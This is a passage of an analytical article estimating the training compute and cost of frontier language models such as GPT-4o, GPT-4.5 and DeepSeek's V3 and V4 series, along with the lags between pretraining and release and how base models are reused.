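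The middle case is close to the 3.6e25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores. This is mildly reassuring, since Amodei's remark and the scores are separate kinds of evidence, but a range this wide would have included almost any plausible answer. Epoch AI treated a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in much the same way, taking "a few tens of millions of dollars" to mean between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP and listing 3.4e25, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

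Company remarks can also refer to other unpublished numbers. Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4e24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had already reported 1.0e25 FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI assumed that the newer model had used at least as much and raised its estimate. Inflection didn't say what figure it used for GPT-4, which may have been higher than Epoch AI's.

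### The dispute over GPT-4o

OpenAI never made a comparable remark about the cost of GPT-4o. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute at 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP (10th to 90th percentile). Nesov's original estimate was higher, at 1e26 FLOP. He pointed to a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, said to have three buildings with about 100,000 H100s in total. One building holds about 32,000, enough to reach 1e26 FLOP in about three months, and he thought it plausible that Microsoft already had one such building when OpenAI was ready to train GPT-4o. By 2026 he had raised his estimate to about 2e26 FLOP by assuming FP8.

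This shows that OpenAI could have done such a run. Believing that it did also requires a reason for the company to use so much compute on a model that was evidently quite small. Nesov's reason was overtraining. For a given amount of training compute, a particular balance of model size and data gives the best performance. A developer that expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text than is optimal by this measure. Reaching the same quality then takes more training compute, but each answer takes less compute to produce.

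Nesov guessed from GPT-4o's price that it has around 100 billion active parameters, since OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens, half the price of Llama 3.1 405B. The compute-optimal size for a mixture-of-experts model trained with 1e26 FLOP would be more like 260 to 370 billion. A model with 100 billion would need about 167 trillion tokens to use that much compute, roughly ten times the optimal number per parameter. Nesov estimated that this much overtraining wastes half the compute, so GPT-4o would perform like a compute-optimal model trained with 5e25 FLOP. But that model would have twice as many active parameters and cost more to run. He put the extra training at about $70 million and thought the savings from running the smaller model would more than cover it.

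A critic called this a strong and surprising claim. Meta did overtrain the smallest of its original Llama 3 models, on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, but that run took less than a hundredth of 1e26 FLOP. Better post-training seemed to the critic a more natural explanation for GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-4. OpenAI was also short of chips, so a large cluster was probably worth more to it than the rental price, and the critic didn't think anyone should infer a model's compute from what its developer could afford. Nesov answered that Microsoft had more than 150,000 H100s at the end of 2023, and that a model with more active parameters would also have used scarce chips, because serving it takes more of them.

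The critic also found a mistake. Nesov had first written that a 100-billion-parameter model would need up to 65 trillion tokens, which gives only 3.9e25 FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate. Nesov corrected the token count but kept his compute total.

The amount of training text is probably the weakest part of the high estimate, and it depends on a model size that outsiders have to guess. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated GPT-4o's size from its speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at about 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30. Erdil concluded that GPT-4o had around 200 billion total parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4, and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two.

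If GPT-4o used all 200 billion parameters for every token, its active size would be 200 billion. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* gives GPT-4's reported active size as 280 billion parameters. If GPT-4o used the same share of its parameters as GPT-4, its active size would be only about 35 billion. The next table applies the operation count to both cases and to Nesov's guess to show how many training tokens each compute estimate would require.

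| Active parameters | 3.8e25 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP | 2e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 181 trillion | 476 trillion | 952 trillion |
| 100 billion | 63 trillion | 167 trillion | 333 trillion |
| 200 billion | 32 trillion | 83 trillion | 167 trillion |

Meta's main pretraining run for Llama 3.1 405B used 15.6 trillion tokens. Nesov thought that OpenAI could reach about 150 trillion by repeating 30 trillion tokens five times, with little harm to the model. With 150 trillion tokens, a 1e26 FLOP run would require at least about 100 billion active parameters, and a 2e26 FLOP run would require about 200 billion. Even Epoch AI's central estimate in the first row looks too high, and a figure near 1e25 seems more plausible.

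Erdil also suspected that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4o from a larger model. If so, part of GPT-4o's performance came from compute spent on the larger model, and imputation would overstate the compute used in its own training run. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, and such inferences from price and speed can be wrong. Erdil suspected the same of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Amodei wrote a few weeks later that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in its training.

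Nesov's and Epoch AI's estimates of GPT-4o's training compute are closer than their figures suggest. Imputation compares a model's benchmark scores with those of efficient reference models, so a heavily overtrained model would appear to have used less compute than it did. By Nesov's reasoning, GPT-4o trained with 1e26 FLOP should score like a model trained with about 5e25, which is well within the error of Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8e25. Better benchmark data wouldn't resolve the disagreement without independent evidence of the model's size.

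Epoch AI has stayed with the lower view. In September 2025 it wrote that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, a limit of about 6e25 FLOP, and gave o3 as an example. If o3 descends from GPT-4o, the same limit applies to GPT-4o. A figure between 3e25 and 1e26 FLOP seems most likely. An estimate of 2e26 FLOP depends on a full building of H100s, three months of FP8 training and a very large amount of text, and there is no direct evidence for any of these.

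### Two estimates for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far. It offers a rare check on imputation, because here outsiders had some evidence about the hardware. The scores gave 6.4e25 FLOP. For its analysis of OpenAI's spending, though, Epoch AI started from the chips, because it had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations. Satellite images of the Goodyear site and a third-party estimate supported its figures for the number of H100s. With BF16 at 40 percent utilization, the two ends of its range work out as follows:

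- 40,000 chips for 90 days give 1.2e26 FLOP
- 100,000 chips for 165 days give 5.6e26 FLOP

The hardware estimate is therefore about two to nine times the imputed one. FP8 would widen the gap, and OpenAI mentioned work on lower precision when it presented the model. To produce only 6.4e25 FLOP in 90 days, the smaller cluster would have had to run at about 21 percent utilization, well below the usual range.

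Other estimates also favour the higher figure, and the imputed one is very likely too low. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* repeated estimates of about ten times GPT-4's compute (which would be around 2e26 FLOP), based on five times the parameters and twice the data, but noted that OpenAI had released no numbers to support them. Epoch AI's own list is inconsistent. Its entry for Claude Opus 4, at 1.5e26 FLOP, describes GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 together as "next-generation" models of possibly comparable scale, although the list has Grok-3 at 4.6e26 and GPT-4.5 at a seventh of that.

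Efficiency gains make this more puzzling. GPT-4.5 came out later than the models Epoch AI fitted its curves to, so it should look as if it used more compute than it did. Something else must have outweighed this effect.

The choice of reference models may explain why estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fitted its curves only to Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It assumed that GPT-4.5 had used ten times GPT-4's compute, or 2.5e26 FLOP, and found that the model scored on trend or slightly above. Because the tenfold figure was assumed, this is a consistency check and not an independent estimate. Still, GPT-4.5's scores are compatible with 2.5e26 FLOP on one reasonable set of curves and 6.4e25 on another. Both figures require extrapolation, because the largest Llama model used only 3.8e25 FLOP.

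The benchmarks may also have missed what the extra pretraining improved. According to Interconnects, OpenAI emphasised fewer hallucinations and better emotional intelligence, and both are hard to test. Many of the usual benchmarks reward mathematics, science and code, where post-training can add a lot for very little compute. For example, Epoch AI judged OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to perform better than GPT-4.5, so imputing compute from benchmark scores would assign GPT-4.1 more compute, but Epoch AI did not give a figure.

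The run may also have gone poorly, so that GPT-4.5 got less out of its compute than other models did. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had intended the model to be GPT-5, but that it never showed a large enough improvement across the board. Their account would fit a high compute figure and disappointing scores, but it would equally fit a successful run whose gains were mostly in areas that benchmarks didn't measure and users didn't notice. Some of the gap could also be due to hardware, if OpenAI used only part of the cluster or lost a lot of time to failures.

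There isn't a strong reason to raise Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o from 3.8e25 FLOP to around 1e26 or higher by applying the same correction. Epoch AI's test covered models up to 3.8e25 FLOP, so GPT-4o is at the edge of the tested range and GPT-4.5 is probably far outside it.

The base model's error at predicting text, before any post-training, would be a better measure of pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for this, which became available in November 2026. They give the log-perplexity of its base models on code held out of training, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Log-perplexity is the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the token that comes next, so lower is better. Raschka takes the results as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, which makes it harder to argue from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores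 that larger runs had stopped helping. The chart of these results plots the models by date rather than compute, so outsiders can't read GPT-4.5's training compute directly off it.

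## What a training run of 1e26 FLOP costs

Outsiders estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute from a rough price, but GPT-4o's price has to be estimated from a disputed compute figure. If OpenAI used 1e26 FLOP to train GPT-4o, the run cost about $140 million at 2024 rental prices. By late 2026, the same run in the same number format would have cost more than that at hourly rental rates, but probably less than half as much under a good long-term contract.

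### The sum for 2024

An H100's peak speed in BF16 is close to 1e15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilization, the arithmetic is:

1e15 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44e18 FLOP per H100-hour

1e26 ÷ 1.44e18 = 69.4 million H100-hours

69.4 million × $2 = $139 million

A cluster of 30,000 H100s would need 96 days. These are the steps behind Nesov's figure of $140 million.

The $2 is a rounded market price. Epoch AI treated it as the industry norm when estimating OpenAI's 2024 spending, and allowed a range of $1.50 to $3. A customer with a small order or a short contract could easily pay more, so the table goes up to $4.

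| Price per H100-hour | 30 percent utilization | 40 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $139 million | $104 million | $83 million |
| $2 | $185 million | $139 million | $111 million |
| $3 | $278 million | $208 million | $167 million |
| $4 | $370 million | $278 million | $222 million |

Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B suggests that 40 percent utilization is slightly high once lost time is counted. At that run's overall rate, 1e26 FLOP would take 81 million H100-hours and cost $162 million at $2 an hour. The number format affects the cost more. In FP8 at 35 percent utilization, the same 1e26 FLOP would take about 40 million H100-hours and cost $79 million.

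### Rental, amortization and purchase

Published costs for a single run can differ twentyfold without anyone having made a mistake. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put GPT-4's final training run at $40 million and the hardware behind it at $800 million. The $800 million is the price of acquiring the chips, servers and networking. The $40 million is an amortized cost, meaning the value that this hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. For the hardware part they used this formula:

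amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of depreciation, which Cottier and colleagues derived from how quickly newer chips offer more speed for the money. At that rate, a chip loses about 28 percent of its value in its first year, so a three-month run uses up roughly 8 percent of the value of new hardware. GPT-4's chips had already been on the market for a while, which lowers their starting value and helps explain why the run cost only 5 percent of their purchase price.

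The formula gives an amortized cost of about $128 million, before electricity, for a 1e26 FLOP run. This assumes 69.4 million H100-hours, or about 7,900 chip-years, and a build cost of $50,000 per chip, based on a 100,000-H100 campus that cost about $5 billion. Building a 30,000-chip cluster at that price would cost $1.5 billion.

The rental and amortized costs are nearly equal here, whereas Cottier and colleagues found that cloud prices gave about twice the amortized cost on average. Their higher ratio reflects public cloud prices, which they expected to be too high for developers with their own hardware or private agreements, while the $2 an hour used here is closer to what a large customer paid. At $4 an hour, the run would cost $278 million, about twice the amortized cost. The $50,000 per chip also covers buildings and power equipment, which keep their value longer than chips do, so the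 amortized estimate of $128 million is probably a little high.

A run of 3e26 FLOP would use about $420 million of the campus's time at $2 per chip-hour, far less than the $5 billion purchase price, and afterwards the chips are free for experiments or for serving customers. But the developer needs the whole campus at once for those months, and nobody keeps 100,000 connected chips available for short rentals, so somebody has to raise the $5 billion first. The purchase price is therefore more useful for judging who can attempt such a run, while the rental or amortized cost is more useful for judging whether it was worth doing.

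### The final run and the rest of research

Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. On that basis, a $139 million run implies $167 million to $556 million of computing, before staff costs. For the four models they studied in detail, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total amortized cost once equity was included. Energy accounted for 2 to 6 percent.

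Final runs are a much smaller part of a whole company's budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs of models it released or announced. Epoch AI based the $5 billion on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8 percent.

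GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million. Combining Epoch AI's low figures for chips, training days and price gives a cost of $130 million for that model, and the high figures give $1.2 billion. The real cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of the total.

For comparison, two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their documents did not establish what each model cost, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of the final runs from Epoch AI's compute figures, using a formula like the one above.

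| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |

A company behind the frontier might spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs, because it can copy what has worked elsewhere and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't really. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose compute is very uncertain. Without them the share falls to 12.2 percent, which is too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research behind Hailuo from the total. Three companies are too few to say much about catching up, but all three spent most of their research compute on something other than the models they released.

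These are shares of spending. The final run's share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often and so yield fewer FLOP per dollar.

Multiplying the cost of a 1e26 FLOP run by ten would overstate the cost of the model, because OpenAI's other $4.5 billion also paid for basic research, synthetic data and models it never released. Some of that work would have gone into later models. The factor of 1.2 to 4 is a better guide to the cost of one model, although Cottier and colleagues based it mainly on GPT-3 and other models of its generation, and the need for experiments may have grown since.

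### Amodei's $100 million and $1 billion

In mid-2024 Amodei said that models then available cost about $100 million to train, and that models costing more like $1 billion were already in training. The $100 million figure fits the arithmetic well. At $2 an hour and 40 percent utilization, it pays for 50 million H100-hours, or 7.2e25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $62 million at $2 an hour and $123 million at $4. Training GPT-4o with 3e25 to 1e26 FLOP would have cost between $42 million and $139 million at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilization, so Amodei's remark doesn't help in choosing between the rival estimates for that model.

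The $1 billion figure is harder to match to a model. At the same price per H100-hour, $1 billion buys 500 million H100-hours, or 7.2e26 FLOP. That would take almost two years on 30,000 H100s and nearly seven months on 100,000. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was probably trained from May to September 2024, is the obvious candidate, but it reaches $1 billion only near the top of Epoch AI's range, and the middle is around $400 million. Grok-3, which xAI trained somewhat later, comes to about $640 million if it used 4.6e26 FLOP.

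Amodei may have been speaking in round powers of ten, in which case $400 million or $640 million is close enough. Or he may have included more than the final run. Applying the factor of 1.2 to 4 to a $400 million run gives $480 million to $1.6 billion for all the compute used to develop the model. But $1 billion looks about twice too high for the final run of any model known to have been in training then. It was also well above the historical trend. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, which would bring it to $1 billion only at the start of 2027.

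### The same run in late 2026

Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. If H100 rents had fallen at the depreciation rate in the amortization formula, an hour that cost $2 in mid-2024 would have cost about 90 cents by late 2026. Rents did fall for a while, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025. By March 2026 the price had risen to $2.35, because demand for running models had surged and AI companies were renewing contracts on their old clusters.

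Prices for short rentals went even higher. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), an H100 cost $2.95 an hour on 28 November. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell during the year while chip rents rose. Cheaper AI services therefore do not mean cheaper training.

These prices are approximate because H100 rental rates vary with the measure used and the month. In mid-October, transactions averaged $2.74 an hour, but the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). On Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, the H100 price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). That increase would add $41 million to the cost of a 1e26 FLOP run.

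Nvidia's GB200 system combines Blackwell chips with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors. Each Blackwell chip in it has a peak of 2.5e15 FLOP per second in BF16 and 5e15 in FP8. A 1e26 FLOP run would take 27.8 million chip-hours in BF16 at 40 percent utilization, or 15.9 million in FP8 at 35 percent.

The hourly chip price is the weakest part of the cost estimate. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists a GB200 from $6.22 an hour, but that is the cheapest offer, and it also lists the B200, a closely related Blackwell chip, from $3.06. Market indexes price the B200 much higher. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, gives $6.62 by SemiAnalysis's index and $8.92 by Ornn's for early December, and EconoTimes reported $9.52 a week earlier. Individual deals vary even more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in November that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50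 to about $11. The table uses $6.22 for a GB200 as the low price and $9.52 for a B200 as the high one.

| Chip and price per hour | BF16 at 40 percent utilization | FP8 at 35 percent |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2, in 2024 | $139 million | $79 million |
| H100 at $2.95 | $205 million | $117 million |
| GB200 at $6.22 | $173 million | $99 million |
| GB200 at $9.52 | $264 million | $151 million |
| GB200 at $2.30, long-term cost | $64 million | $37 million |

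For someone renting GPUs by the hour, the price of 1e26 FLOP rose between 2024 and 2026. Switching from BF16 to FP8 saves more than switching from the H100 to the GB200. A GB200 is cheaper only if it rents for less than 2.5 times the price of an H100, or less than about $7.40 per hour when an H100 is $2.95. Utilization could change the comparison, since there is less public evidence about it for Blackwell than for the H100. At 30 percent utilization instead of 40, each BF16 figure would be a third higher.

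But hardly any frontier developer rents this way. In early 2026, half the providers SemiAnalysis asked could not supply even 64 H100s or H200s, let alone 30,000. The big AI companies sign contracts for four or five years, often for tens of thousands of chips, and pay much less per hour. The $2.30 in the table comes from an estimate of one such deal. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, calculated that Anthropic would pay Google $1.60 an hour for its newest TPU, up to 30 percent less than a GB200 costs. This implies about $2.30 for the GB200, a quarter of the highest rental price.

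The estimated TPU price of $1.60 an hour seems fairly sound, although neither Google nor Anthropic has published the actual figure. At that price, the 600,000 TPUs Anthropic is renting would cost $42 billion over five years, which is consistent with the $49 billion increase in order backlog that Google's cloud division reported for the quarter. The chip's peak speed is about 10 percent below the GB200's, and Patel and colleagues think Anthropic could reach 40 percent utilization. At that utilization, 1e26 FLOP would cost about $50 million in BF16.

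The difference between long-term costs and rents makes it hard to estimate what current frontier models cost to train. If GPT-6 Astra's pretraining used 100,000 Blackwell chips for 90 to 120 days, it took 216 to 288 million chip-hours. At $2.30 an hour that is $500 million to $660 million, and at $6.22 it is $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion. OpenAI most likely paid closer to the lower range, because it would have arranged capacity well before rents rose. The same cluster could do a 1e26 FLOP run in about 12 days in BF16, or a week in FP8.

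## How long base models wait before release

A run of 1e26 FLOP may now take less than two weeks, but users wait much longer for the finished model. In the cases with reasonably good dates, the first release came between six weeks and eight months after pretraining ended. The developer may then build more products on the same base model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, was still releasing new models built on one base model 11 months after that base model first came out.

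### From the end of pretraining to the first release

Developers rarely publish when pretraining ended, so some of the dates below are only the earliest or latest possible dates, inferred from statements that a model was still training or that testing had already begun.

| Model | End of pretraining | First release | Lag | What filled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | By early August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 7 to 8 months | Safety research, post-training, preparing the product |
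| Llama 3.1 405B | After mid-April 2024 | 23 July 2024 | About 3 months at most | Longer context, post-training |
| GPT-4.5 | Probably September 2024 | 27 February 2025 | 5 to 6 months | Post-training, disappointing results, a shortage of chips |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Not published | 26 December 2024 | At least 2.5 days | Longer context, post-training |
| Grok-3 | November 2024 to early January 2025 | 17 February 2025 | 1.5 to 3 months | Not published |
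| Olmo 3 32B | Not published | November 2025 | At least 11 days | Mid-training, longer context, post-training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Before 24 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 (preview), 31 July 2026 (final) | Over 3 months to the final version | Post-training, then a second round of it |

GPT-4 has the longest lag in the table. The LifeArchitect page *GPT 4* quotes OpenAI as saying it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. OpenAI's system card dates the start of this work to early August 2022. OpenAI evaluated the model, trained it to refuse certain requests and prepared monitoring. The weights released in March therefore differed slightly from those of August, though they presumably came from the same pretraining run. It's unclear how much of the time this work required, since OpenAI could have had a usable model earlier and held it back.

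GPT-3.5 may have waited even longer. ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"* puts the end of GPT-3.5's training in early 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November. But OpenAI had already offered developers other models from the GPT-3.5 series, so part of the delay came from reusing an existing model.

Meta and xAI released their models sooner after training. When Meta released the smaller Llama 3 models in April 2024, it said that the 405-billion-parameter model was still training. Towards AI described Grok-3 as still in training in November 2024, and Musk announced in early January that pretraining was complete. Competition may have shortened the wait after GPT-4, but a few cases from different companies aren't enough to establish a trend.

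DeepSeek published the length of its V3 run but not the dates. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, or about 54 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 chips. Extending the context took another 119,000 chip-hours and post-training took 5,000, which together would take about two and a half days on the full cluster.

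The real lag was probably longer, because those 5,000 hours exclude experiments and the training of other models used to train V3. DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from one of its R1 models, although it released R1 itself almost a month after V3. R1 in turn started from V3's base model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If the R1 model used to train V3 had the same base, DeepSeek must have finished pretraining that base early enough to train a reasoning model before completing V3. If it had an older base, we can't infer anything about the lag from it. Either way, DeepSeek did not release these models in the order it trained them.

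Post-training had become more elaborate by 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. DeepSeek released previews of V4 in April and the final V4-Flash at the end of July, so dating the base model from the final version would place it at least three months too late.

### The dates of the GPT-4.5 run

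The GPT-4.5 dates come mostly from press reports, which disagree about when the run ended. OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", and Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024) dates the announcement to 28 May. OpenAI didn't name the model, but the Wall Street Journal later reported that the company had been ready by May for a large run of Orion, OpenAI's internal name for GPT-4.5.

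Most of the evidence puts the end of training in September. A source told The Verge that OpenAI researchers held a happy hour that month to celebrate finishing, according to OODA Loop (2024). A Bloomberg article on NDTV reported that OpenAI finished "an initial round of training" in September. Epoch AI uses the same dates in its spending estimate, but it may have relied on the same reports.

The Wall Street Journal, however, reported that OpenAI had expected the run to last through November. That plan, made in May, is weaker evidence than the account of a party in September, though the phrase "initial round" means more pretraining could have followed. If the run continued to the end of November, the lag was only three months.

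OpenAI may also have trained the model more than once. *The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report of at least two large training runs for Orion, each lasting several months. In the table, we assume that the May 2024 run produced the released weights.

Post-training and weak results probably account for most of the wait. In October, The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to release the model by December. According to the Bloomberg article, by mid-November OpenAI had been putting it through a months-long post-training process, and it still fell short of what the company wanted to release.

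A GPU shortage added to the delay. Altman had planned to give Plus and Pro subscribers GPT-4.5 at the same time, but OpenAI couldn't serve both groups. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-4.5 to Pro users only*, the company first limited it to the $200-a-month Pro tier and expected tens of thousands more GPUs the following week. This delay was short compared with the months of post-training, and it had more effect on who could use the model than on the official release date.

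Some base models are never released. The same Bloomberg article reported that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have been given its size and cost. In November 2024, Anthropic still planned to release the model, but it never did. A table of released models leaves out such cases, so it makes the typical wait look shorter and more predictable than it is.

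### One base model behind many releases

The second delay comes from reusing a base model after its first release. DeepSeek is a good test case because it publishes much more than OpenAI does about which base models its releases are built on. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), which records every change to the models it offers developers, lists new or updated models on 14 dates from V3 in December 2024 to October 2026. The last column below counts from the first release of the original base model, so the real ages are somewhat higher.

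| Release | Date | Base model | Minimum age of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | New | – |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | V3 | 1 month |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | V3 | 3 months |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | V3 | 5 months |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | V3, with further pretraining | 8 months |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | Same as V3.1 | 9 months |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, with a new attention method | 9 months |
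| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Same as V3.2-Exp | 11 months |
| V4-Pro and V4-Flash previews | 24 April 2026 | New, one for each model | – |
| V4-Flash, final version | 31 July 2026 | V4-Flash | 3 months |
| V4-Pro, final version | 13 August 2026 | Probably V4-Pro | 4 months |
| V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | 21 August 2026 | Probably V4-Flash | 4 months |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | New | – |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | Probably V4.1-Flash | 1 month |

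A new base model came out on only three of the 14 dates. If we count V4-Pro and V4-Flash separately, and also count V3.2-Speciale, a variant released the same day as V3.2, the share is 4 in 16.

The evidence for these lineages varies. DeepSeek names R1's base and says it "only re-post-trained" V4-Flash for the July release. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same number of training tokens and chip-hours for V3-0324 as for V3. This fits a shared base, although the paper may have repeated V3's figures. The three entries marked "probably" are inferred from the names and the short gaps between releases. V4.1-Flash is almost certainly a new network, because DeepSeek calls it the smallest member of a new architecture family.

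Whether V3.1 and V3.2-Exp had new bases depends on what counts as new. DeepSeek credited post-training for V3.1's better use of tools, but vpssos' *DeepSeek-V3.1 Released* adds that the company had first extended V3's pretraining. V3.2-Exp changed the attention mechanism, which also required further training. If any additional next-token training makes a base new, the count rises from three of the 14 dates to five. The lower count is the right one for dating the original training run.

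Version numbers don't reliably show whether a release has a new base model. V3.1 and V4.1 both look like minor updates, but V3.1 reused the previous base and V4.1-Flash did not. Higher benchmark scores are not much better as a sign, because post-training alone can raise them. V3-0324 scored 59.4 percent on the AIME mathematics competition, up from 39.6 percent for V3. With only new post-training, the final V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, far exceeded the preview of the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on DeepSeek's agent tests (multi-step tasks that require tools).

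Developers have several reasons to release a model without training a new base. DeepSeek's V3.1-Terminus fixed problems that users had reported, such as answers that mixed Chinese and English. In *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, Raschka thinks V3.2-Exp was meant to get other companies' software ready for the model that followed. Raschka also thinks a year between major releases is reasonable because each one takes so much work. DeepSeek took 16 months to go from V3 to V4.

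### What a release date implies

Training of the released weights must end by the release date, so if the length of the run is known, we can work out the latest date it could have started. DeepSeek-V3 was released on 26 December 2024 and needed about 57 days of training on its cluster, including the later stages, so DeepSeek must have begun by about 30 October.

The date also limits how much compute the available hardware could have supplied for training, but the amount actually used can be far lower. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. By that estimate, OpenAI could have done such a run with around half of its chips in three months. But it also needed chips for experiments and serving users, and You thought that using so many on one run "would be pretty irresponsible". GPT-5,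 released that August, was trained with less than 1e27 FLOP.

A model's release date doesn't show how early its base model could have been pretrained. DeepSeek built V3.2, released in December 2025, on a base model trained in 2024, but the release date would have fit a base trained in autumn 2025 equally well. An earliest date has to come from other evidence, such as an announcement that a training run has started. The model's knowledge of recent events can also help, but the developer may have added it to an older base through later training.

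The lags in the first table give a rough estimate of when pretraining ended for a model known to be the first release of a new base. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024. If its base was new and the lag was between six weeks and eight months, pretraining ended between mid-September 2023 and the end of March 2024. The hardware ceiling should then be based on the clusters of that period, not those of May. The lag range comes from a few cases, and a shorter lag is quite possible.

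### A worked example with probabilities

Suppose that a developer releases an updated model with a later declared knowledge cutoff and a new price. Bayes' rule combines these clues with how often the developer's releases have new bases:

odds after the clue = odds before × (probability of the clue with a new base ÷ probability with a reused base)

DeepSeek's record since V3 gives prior odds of 3 to 11, or a probability of 21 percent. The probabilities of the clues are harder to find. The values here are partly guesses:

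| Clue | With a new base | With a reused base | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed declared cutoff | 80 percent | 20 percent | 4 |
| Changed price | 80 percent | 30 percent | 2.7 |

DeepSeek's record gives the 30 percent some support, since three of its 11 dates with a reused base came with price changes. DeepSeek's *Important Update* (2025) announced new prices together with V3.1, and DeepSeek (2026) lists a price cut of more than half with V3.2-Exp. The company also introduced separate peak and off-peak prices with the final V4-Pro. The cutoff figures are guesses that allow for exceptions in both directions, since a new base can have an old cutoff and further training can give an old base a later one.

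The changed cutoff raises the odds that the base is new from 0.27 to 1.09, a probability of 52 percent. The changed price raises them to 2.9, or 74 percent. This calculation assumes that the two clues are independent given whether the base is new, which is doubtful because extra pretraining on an old base could lead a developer to change both. If the price adds nothing once the cutoff is known, the probability stays at 52 percent.

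The choice of family matters about as much as the clues:

| Releases used for the prior | New bases | Before the clues | After the cutoff | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 to V3.2 | 1 of 8 | 13 percent | 36 percent | 60 percent |
| DeepSeek's change log since May 2024 | 3 of 20 | 15 percent | 41 percent | 65 percent |
| DeepSeek since V3 | 3 of 14 | 21 percent | 52 percent | 74 percent |
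| An imagined developer that replaces its base every second time | 1 of 2 | 50 percent | 80 percent | 91 percent |

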